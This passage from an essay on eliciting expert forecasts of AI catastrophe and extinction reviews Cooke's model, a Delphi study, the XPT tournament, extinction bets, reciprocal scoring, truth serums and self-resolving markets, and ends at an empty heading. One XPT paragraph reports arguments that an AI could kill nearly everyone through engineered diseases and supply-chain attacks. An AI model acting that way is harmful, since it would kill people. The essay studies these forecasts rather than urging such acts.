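To calculate an expert's calibration score, the organiser compares the share of true answers that landed in each bin, $s_i$, with the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert, $p_i$. With $N$ seed questions, the mismatch is $2N\sum s_i\ln(s_i/p_i)$. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, which the organiser calculates from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

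Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For one question it is $\sum p_i\ln(p_i/r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the fraction of the plausible scale that bin $i$ takes up. An expert who always says "somewhere between 2 and 98" may be well calibrated but will score close to zero on information.

Three invented experts answered ten seed questions, such as what score a named AI system got on a test marked out of 100. For simplicity, each expert's ranges all have the same width and sit in the middle of the scale.

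| Expert | Width of 90% range | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 points | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 80% |
| B | 20 points | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 20% |
| C | 10 points | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

C's ranges are the most informative, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. The model excludes anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, here 0.05. If A, B and C put the probability of a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 40%, the plain average is 17.3% and Cooke's weighted average is 3.6%.

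With so few seed questions, the weights depend heavily on luck. A and B differ in where two of the ten answers fell, and that difference cuts the calibration score from 0.83 to 0.10.

The seed questions also have to resemble the question that matters. Willy Aspinall used Cooke's model in the 1990s to advise on the volcano in Montserrat, and volcanologists can be tested on other volcanoes. No seed question resembles a conceptual claim about future AI. For the claim that models' bad behaviour in tests is role-play, an organiser could ask experts how often particular models misbehaved, but someone who knows those rates may still be confused about what role-play is. For extinction, organisers could use questions about the next few years of AI progress. That would probably change little, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported almost no relationship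 between people's short-term accuracy in the XPT and their estimates of long-term risk.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The study covered 24 categories of risk, which earlier researchers had distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. For each category, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that organisations adopt pragmatic ones. In each round, the experts gave reasons, saw their peers' responses and could revise their own.

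The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new safeguards were adopted. "Dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, had the highest average, at 21.5%. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the panel put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. It still put all 24 above 5%.

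These numbers are much less alarming than they sound, because a harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% while thinking of disasters that differ a hundredfold in severity.

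The answers can't easily be added up either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be $1-0.9^{18} = 85\%$. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe were also a case of dangerous capabilities, the total would be only 21.5%. Asking the experts directly for the total would have shown where in this range their beliefs lay.

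Saeri and colleagues expected the rounds to remove disagreement caused by misread definitions or hasty reasoning, and to leave genuine disagreement. The panel's averages give a clear ordering at the top. On average, the panel also assigned the main responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and rated users and the public as most vulnerable. But averages reveal little about how closely individuals agreed. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's mean. With 60 experts, an interval that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points among individual answers.

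The question about harm to AI systems themselves was a problem because the severity scale had no entry for AI systems as victims. The instructions were to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing more than a judgement of the risk's importance. More evidence about AI would not settle that kind of disagreement, though it could narrow one about, say, how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks.

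### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was a much longer exercise. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so that can't be right.)

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next the organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams, and finally each mixed team saw another team's forecasts and arguments. The teams wrote up the main arguments for high and low answers. Participants could win money for accurate short-term forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting what others will say.

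The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the median probabilities for AI:

| Outcome | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
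| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median probabilities for catastrophe and extinction from any cause by 2100: 9% and 1% among superforecasters, and 20% and 6% among experts. People sometimes confuse these extinction figures with the ones for AI. Even Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, recalled the AI figures as 6% and 1% when speaking to Rodriguez and Harris.

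Experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI will cause a huge disaster at all, although many of their arguments were about whether it could kill nearly everyone. Experts' median for AI catastrophe, which leaves up to nine-tenths of humanity alive, was already 5.6 times the superforecasters', and the ratio rose to 7.9 for extinction. In the arguments about extinction, sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI could use methods such as engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

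### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Real forecasters start from different credences and may not update them coherently, so they can go on disagreeing after they share their credences. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same credences and update them coherently can't go on disagreeing once their current credences are common knowledge between them.

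Some participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought that the persuasion "seemed to be spread too thinly over 59 questions". The organisers asked people to focus on at least 15 questions each, but McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and a dozen teammates they knew only by mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

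A better format probably wouldn't have helped much. A later project brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still barely converged. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants understood each other's arguments by the end.

Perhaps the participants had too little knowledge to share. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and met many superforecasters who thought recent progress was hype. They were not generally careless, however. Astral Codex Ten points out that the groups gave similar answers on questions with a long record, such as global warming, and disagreed mainly about things that had never happened. The institute also asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their earlier views.

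Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains surprisingly little. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume AGI by 2070 and then give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. If the groups had differed mainly about timing, the assumption should have brought them close together. Instead the ratio between them fell only from about nine to six. (The first number in each pair was about extinction from AI and the second about extinction in general, so the comparison is rough.)

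Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and felt freer to do so about distant dates because those forecasts wouldn't be checked soon. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The difference between their short-run and long-run forecasts is weak evidence of this bias, because anyone who expects AI to be safe until it becomes very powerful should give ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. Their misjudgment of other people's forecasts is harder to justify, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

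Finally, people may disagree about how fragile the world is. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear disasters, which one wouldn't expect if they disagreed only about how AI works. Selection may have strengthened this correlation. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter guessed that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. Some of the correlation may also come from how people put numbers on very unlikely events. Someone who writes 1% for anything that seems very unlikely will give higher answers on every subject than someone who writes 0.001%.

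The fragile-world explanation fits the most evidence. It accounts for the correlation across subjects, and for why neither longer discussion nor assuming a date for AGI reduced disagreement. It also suggests that organisers should spend some of the time on how well societies recover from disasters in general, since arguments about AI alone may never address the source of the disagreement.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

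A public event in March 2026 had a much quicker effect. Nate Soares, who had estimated 77% when reviewing Carlsmith's argument, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has matched answers for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

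The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. How much they moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments:

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
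| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what we would expect if the talk worked by giving people new arguments, since those who had already heard them had less to learn. It may also help explain the XPT results, since many participants had settled views before they began. But the groups started at similar levels, so people who knew little about the arguments already thought extinction or disempowerment about as likely as the experts in the room did. The expert row includes only two people, so it provides very little evidence.

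The results don't show whether people changed their answers because of what they learned or because of social pressure. They had just spent an hour in a room with a persuasive speaker when they saw the same questions again. They answered anonymously, which helps, but there was no comparison group and nobody asked them again a month later. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and the two people on stage had written the survey. The coarse answer ranges also made the shift look larger than it was. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean changed by only six points.

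The direction of the change was also predictable, because the title showed which side the speaker would take. A coherent audience would have allowed for the talk beforehand, as Carlsmith tried to allow for his later fear. The arguments may have been better than people expected, or the audience may have given too little thought to what the other side would say. Organisers could test this by having half of the audience hear an equally able sceptic first. If both halves sided with whoever they heard last, the final answers would deserve little weight.

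### Telling information from conformity

When people agree after a discussion, they may have pooled what they know or merely moved towards the middle, and these often lead to different numbers. Suppose two experts would both have given a claim 5%, but one has seen an experiment that raised her credence to 20%, and the other has seen an unrelated experiment that raised his to 10%. The first experiment multiplied the odds by 4.75 and the second by about 2.1. If each accepts the other's evidence, both should move to about 35%, which is higher than either expert's estimate before the discussion. If they settle on 15%, they have averaged their numbers and ignored some of the evidence. However, if both had seen the same experiment, they would have nothing to pool, and moving to 35% would count it twice.

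An organiser can separate the two effects more directly by showing a random half of the group only the other members' reasons and the other half only their probabilities. People who see only probabilities may change their estimates because they reasonably trust their colleagues' judgement, rather than to conform. But if they change their estimates as much as the people who see reasons, the discussion has added little information. Asking everyone again in private a few weeks later would show whether they still hold their new views.

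When questions resolve, organisers can also check whether discussion makes people more accurate. It did in the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's team in an earlier tournament on world politics. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that teams of the top 2% of forecasters did better than their members' individual accuracy predicted, and wrote more and longer explanations and comments. This is good evidence that skilled people can share information without falling into groupthink. But these forecasters would soon learn who was right, which may have made them more willing to abandon a bad argument.

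The XPT's groups still disagreed after four months of contact, which suggests that conformity was not strong and that their medians represent two largely separate judgements. A panel that had converged on 1.5% would have looked more authoritative but might have given a funder less information.

### Cost and the shortage of experts

All of these methods take a lot of time. One XPT participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics. At that pace, 15 questions would take over 22 hours and all 59 would take about 88, not counting time spent reading other participants' arguments. Delphi and IDEA also need an experienced facilitator, and Cooke's model needs someone to find good seed questions.

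Money solves only part of the problem, because few people are qualified to make these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks and of losing control of AI. Participants thought a useful estimate requires someone who knows both the relevant field, such as biological weapons, and how AI is developing. Such people are rarer than experts in either subject. Even they struggle without test results or past incidents to calibrate on, so a larger budget for elicitation can't replace research that produces such evidence.

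Workshop participants considered generalist forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists. Generalists may do as well on some questions, but it is unclear whether they could judge how much a language model helps with one technical step of a cyberattack. Language models could also simulate the experts. Jackson and colleagues mention promising studies in which the models' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers, and they advise putting simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi. They also warn of circularity, since the models making the estimates are closely related to the ones whose danger is in question.

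Delphi works by showing people considerations they had missed, so it needs participants who know different things. The 241 language models that Kauk surveyed nearly all gave the same answer before any discussion, so a Delphi among them would end in the first round without pooling any information.

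## Rewarding accuracy when there is no outcome

Discussion can give experts better information, but it doesn't make them work hard or say what they believe. Tournament organisers normally encourage both by paying for accuracy, but for extinction and conceptual claims they have no outcome to base the payment on. They can instead arrange for the money to be paid early, or pay people according to how their answers compare with others'.

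### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect, so the sceptic has to pay in advance. In the best-known bet of this kind, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). The world doesn't count as ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

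Doubling money in 13 years takes a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan saw the deal as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the deal differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at a real rate of 3%, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and extinction would cancel either debt. The bank would be the better choice whether the chance of extinction was 1% or 99%. In the first section's example, a 10% risk justified about one extra percentage point of interest, but that holds only for a pessimist who has no cheaper way to get money now.

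The sceptic also has to worry about default, because a pessimist who spends the money may have none left in 2030. If Caplan had asked for security, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside $200 to receive $100, leaving him less to spend before the end of the world than without the bet. Such bets therefore depend on trust, which tends to keep the stakes small. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the most important uncertainty was whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet and settle it.

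Even this bet doesn't reveal what Yudkowsky believed. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election. He explained in the comments that he wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival, and that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view.

Pessimists have since accepted much worse terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying a second pessimist $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030, a real interest rate of about 19% a year. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet by a sceptic who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. The sceptic gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, they will pay back €20,000,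 adjusted for inflation. The pessimists could probably have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere. They may have wanted publicity for the risk, or money for the campaign before it was too late. Either motive is consistent with a high credence in extinction, but nobody can calculate that credence from the terms of the bets.

Small probabilities are even harder to measure this way. A 1% chance of extinction over 13 years justifies less than 0.1 percentage points of extra interest a year, far less than a lender would add for the risk of default.

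### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two teams that don't communicate, and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to look for the truth as well.

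But people could also win by agreeing on something else. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a large prize only if all three give the same number. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three agree on any of these numbers, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Each number is therefore an equilibrium, and the prize alone gives nobody a reason to prefer the one based on serious modelling.

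Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria with two assumptions. The first is that Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know this. The second is that everyone believes anyone who does the serious modelling will reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling themselves.

Anna alone is enough in this example because the prize requires unanimity. In a real tournament the target is the other team's median, which one diligent forecaster among fifty can hardly move. If the other 49 people answer 100 million, anyone trying to predict them should too. Organisers therefore need most of the panel to be diligent, and the members need to know that most of them are. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if a tournament contains many weak forecasters, the skilled ones will predict the weak answer and everyone will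 converge on it.

The second assumption is harder to accept for AI. The XPT's experts and superforecasters still gave very different probabilities of extinction after four months of discussion.

Karger and colleagues also offer a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Let $\theta$ be the true answer, $\bar f$ the average of the other forecasts, $\alpha$ the weight a forecaster puts on being right and $\pi$ the weight she puts on matching the others. Once she has done her research, she chooses the forecast $f$ that makes $\alpha(f-\theta)^2+\pi(f-\bar f)^2$ as small as she can expect it to be, which is

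$$f=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\theta]+\frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\bar f].$$

This is a weighted average of her estimate of the truth and her estimate of the other forecasts. (The published formula leaves out the division by $\alpha+\pi$. The weights must sum to one, or a forecaster with $\alpha=\pi=1$ who expects both quantities to be 10% would report 20%.)

In the model, everyone receives unbiased evidence and has no earlier opinion, so a forecaster's best guess of the others' average is her own estimate, and she reports it honestly. A forecaster who knows she holds a minority view will instead shift her report toward the average she expects. If she believes 30%, expects the others to average 2%, and cares equally about telling the truth and winning the prize, she will report 16%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report 4.8%.

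Paying forecasters for agreement can discourage honest reports even when they all interpret evidence the same way. Suppose they all give a claim 10%, and each then privately sees the result of one experiment. The result is alarming with 80% probability if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. An alarming result should raise a forecaster's credence to 31%, and a reassuring one should lower it to 3%. But a forecaster who sees an alarming result expects only 38% of the others to have seen one, so she expects their honest answers to average 13.5%. If she wants only the prize for agreement, she should report 13.5%. If the others reason the same way, their answers will be closer to 10% than she assumed, so she should move closer to 10% too. The only stable result is for everyone to ignore their own experiment and report 10%. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved a general version of this in 2014,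 showing that payment for agreement elicits only what everybody knows in common.

The proposed remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. This works for an obscure article that anyone would accept after reading it, but it helps much less with an argument that most readers find unconvincing, because the median answer won't move however many people read it. Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers, so organisers need to keep membership anonymous or score people against several teams.

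### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. In the first group, they promised $100 each to the five people with the best Brier scores. In the second, they promised the same to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they drew five winners at random.

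For the main measure, the researchers squared the distance between each person's central estimate and the true value, then standardised the result against the control group, so a lower score is better. The secondary measure used all five points of each forecast, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

| Group | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, secondary measure |
|---|---|---|---|
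| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring was as good as Brier scoring, and both groups beat the controls. On the secondary measure, reciprocal scoring achieved only about two-thirds of the improvement that Brier scoring did. That may not matter much, because the secondary measure penalises honest ranges. A good 5th percentile should usually lie well below the true value, but this measure counts the distance as an error, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The Brier group may therefore have scored better because it was more confident. Judging by the groups' median answers, it gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

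The bigger limitation is that participants had to predict a panel of 17 superforecasters whom the researchers had offered prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes. Participants could reasonably assume that the panel was trying to predict the actual temperature in Sydney, so predicting the panel was almost the same task. Nobody can pay a panel for accuracy on an unresolvable question. The two teams would then be predicting each other, and neither team's pay would depend on the truth. Organisers could test this arrangement by running two such teams on short-term questions, never mentioning the real outcomes, and checking the answers afterwards.

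A second study came closer to these conditions. In the summer of 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters, spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, first with no new policy and then under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The researchers asked them to imagine the government adopting each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, so that a useful policy wouldn't look harmful just because governments adopt it in bad times.

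The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent over 40,000 deaths that year, and they ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last. Later research supported some of their judgments, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Support was weaker for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked the best single policy, though the studies defined such orders differently.

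Agreement between the teams doesn't show that either was right. Astral Codex Ten said that even matching the best published study of such policies would not have been very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the study and repeated its results. The forecasts of deaths without any new policy, which did resolve, were far too low. For 2020, the forecasters' median was 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. That was near their 75th percentile, an ordinary miss. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September, almost three times as many. The teams could still have been right about which policies worked best.

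In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted to sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%. These forecasters had been chosen for their track records and had no strong reason to think the other team was badly wrong about the subject. Forecasters who think the other side's probability of extinction is ten times too low have a much stronger reason to misreport their beliefs.

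### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist, published another way to reward honesty in 2004. Bayesian truth serum doesn't pay people for agreeing. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the respondents will choose each answer. The method then pays more for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. A respondent who chose answer $k$ receives

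$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+w\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of respondents who chose answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, $y_j$ is this respondent's own prediction, and $w$ is a positive weight that the organiser sets. The first term rewards choosing an answer that is more common than predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

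Suppose an organiser asks many researchers whether current AI systems can suffer. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes get $\ln(0.3/0.2)=0.405$ from the first term, and those who said no get $\ln(0.7/0.8)=-0.134$. With $w=1$, everyone loses 0.028 on the second term for the inaccurate prediction. The totals are 0.377 for a yes and −0.162 for a no. Across 100 people, the 30 who said yes gain about 11.3 in total and the 70 who said no lose the same amount, so the organiser only moves money from one group to the other.

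This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher who believes that AI systems can suffer will take her own view as a sign that the belief is fairly common, so she will predict a higher share of "yes" answers than a sceptic would. She therefore expects the average prediction, which includes the sceptics' predictions, to be too low, and expects to score higher by answering "yes". By the same reasoning, a sceptic expects to score higher by answering "no".

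The argument assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion might be, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. They must also reason by the rules of probability and expect others to be honest. The argument needs many respondents, because with only ten, one person switching to an answer raises its share by ten percentage points and so makes it look surprisingly common. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to language models, notes that Prelec's main formula is for an infinite population. Prelec also gave a version for as few as three respondents, which leaves out the people it is comparing.

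The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed for small groups in 2012, is easier to follow. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) describes the payment. The organiser takes another respondent's prediction, say that 20% will answer yes. If you answer yes, the organiser raises it by a fixed amount, perhaps to 30%, and if you answer no, lowers it to 10%. The organiser then rewards you for how well the adjusted number predicts a third person's answer, and separately for your own prediction. You should therefore answer yes exactly when you think yes is more common than the other respondent predicted. But if people hold many shades of opinion and can only answer yes or no, their threshold for answering yes depends partly on their expectations about each other. If the question is whether the risk of extinction is "high", that threshold may differ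 from the one the organiser had in mind.

Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 online experiment in which Prelec's method made survey answers more honest. That is useful for conceptual claims, where an organiser mostly wants to know what people think. But honest answers can be wrong, and respondents who understand "suffer" differently will still be answering different questions.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

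In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same comparison to find the right answer. The organiser picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. In the example about suffering, the organiser would pick yes, even though 70% of respondents said no.

The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people who don't know say yes, because it is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% say yes, and the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 40% of the answers, more than the 25% predicted, and it is correct. The rule works here because the people who know the right answer also know that the mistake is common.

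On AI risk, each side thinks it understands the other's error. Under the rule, a skewed sample can also look like hidden knowledge. In the survey imagined earlier, 18% of the invited researchers were worried about extinction, but 40% of those who replied were, because worried people replied more often. If respondents predict 20% because they are thinking of the whole field, worry will look surprisingly popular, but only because of who replied.

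The error can also go the other way. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If 30% of a panel say that the risk is above 10%, but the average prediction is 35% because the worried members overestimate how many others agree with them, the rule picks "below 10%". Nobody in either case has shown any knowledge of AI that the others lack. An organiser should at least tell respondents who is on the panel before asking them to predict its answers, and should treat a surprising answer as a reason to ask its supporters what they know.

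### Markets that settle themselves

Another problem with markets for distant dates is that traders won't lock up money for eighty years. Astral Codex Ten suggests a chain of markets. Today's market pays according to a market's price in about five years, that market pays according to the price of the next one, and only the last pays on the real outcome. This might work for whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. For extinction, the last market doesn't work because nobody can collect on a "yes". Its price should therefore be close to zero whatever traders believe, and because traders in the earlier markets will know that, those prices should be close to zero too.

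A self-resolving market never refers to the outcome. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and make their own. After each prediction the market closes with some fixed probability. With a 5% chance, for instance, it would last for 20 predictions on average. The final prediction $r$ then stands in for the truth. A trader who moved the prediction from $q_0$ to $q_1$ receives

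$$r\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

A trader who raised the market's probability from 10% to 15% gains 0.035 if the market closes at 20% and loses 0.034 if it closes at 5%. The last few traders get a flat fee because too few people trade after them to check their estimates.

The final trader can serve as a judge because she has seen everyone else's predictions as well as her own evidence. If she saw only one other prediction, whoever made it could mislead her by exaggerating. Having many independent traders in between dilutes any single exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the others are honest.

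The number of later traders needed depends on how informative their evidence is. If each sees a clue that points the right way 80% of the time, the proof guarantees that 21 of them are enough to keep a trader's expected final prediction within one percentage point of her own credence. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the guarantee requires 461. These numbers are cautious upper limits, but evidence about extinction is probably closer to the 55% case. The proof also assumes that traders start with the same credence and that their evidence is independent conditional on the truth. Researchers who have read the same papers lack this independence, and the XPT's participants pretty clearly didn't start with the same credence.

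*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises a concern about the assumption that each person trades only once. Trading closes at a random time to stop the last trader from abusing her power, since she can't know that she is last. Someone with several accounts could weaken that protection by making many of the late trades.

There is little evidence from real traders. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the results of earlier tests of such payment schemes as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so the market's success doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had expected to be paid on the final prices.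 According to the review, there is no other reason to expect an ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price to work, because the price would be a bubble with no underlying value.

Newer proposals aim to get traders to reveal their evidence. In *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), experts trade with play money and explain their reasoning in a chat. A random draw then picks the winning side, with "yes" having a 70% chance of winning if the final price is 70%. The paper argues that experts could easily come to share what they know and trade as if the truth would decide the winner, but it acknowledges relying partly on informal reasoning from data on a conventional market. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting people submit evidence with or without a trade, and settling the market on that evidence. Someone then has to judge the evidence, and the usual guarantees of honesty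 fail when the judges can also trade. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that had people trade in a self-resolving market and then compared its prices with real outcomes.

### The best predictors of other people in the XPT

The XPT is the largest use of reciprocal scoring for extinction questions so far. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted the forecasts of the experts and of the superforecasters. The reciprocal score depended only on their predictions of these two groups' forecasts, so it gave participants no reason to disguise their own view, but also no direct reward for thinking harder about it.

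Hadshar and the organisers compared everyone's median forecasts for AI with those of the fifth of each group who predicted others best:

| Outcome by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

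The best predictors gave lower probabilities in every row, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern for catastrophe and extinction from all sources. If people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting the world, this is evidence that the risk is lower than the experts' median. Some short-run evidence supports that link. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that outcomes depend partly on luck, so comparing forecasters with the combined forecasts of their peers can give a less noisy measure of skill.

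But the pattern has other explanations. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they predicted each other better. They predicted experts no better than the experts did. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may already know what their colleagues think. The experts' row is also based on just five people.

People may also score well because they guess other people's views by starting from their own, and their own view happens to be typical. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and everyone guesses halfway between that and their own forecast. Someone who believes 1% predicts the median exactly, while someone who believes 20% guesses 10.5% and scores badly. Pessimists would then score badly for being unusual, whether or not they were right. This can't explain all of the results, since the best superforecasters were well below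 their group's median for extinction, but it could explain much of the difference among experts.

### When the skilled majority is wrong

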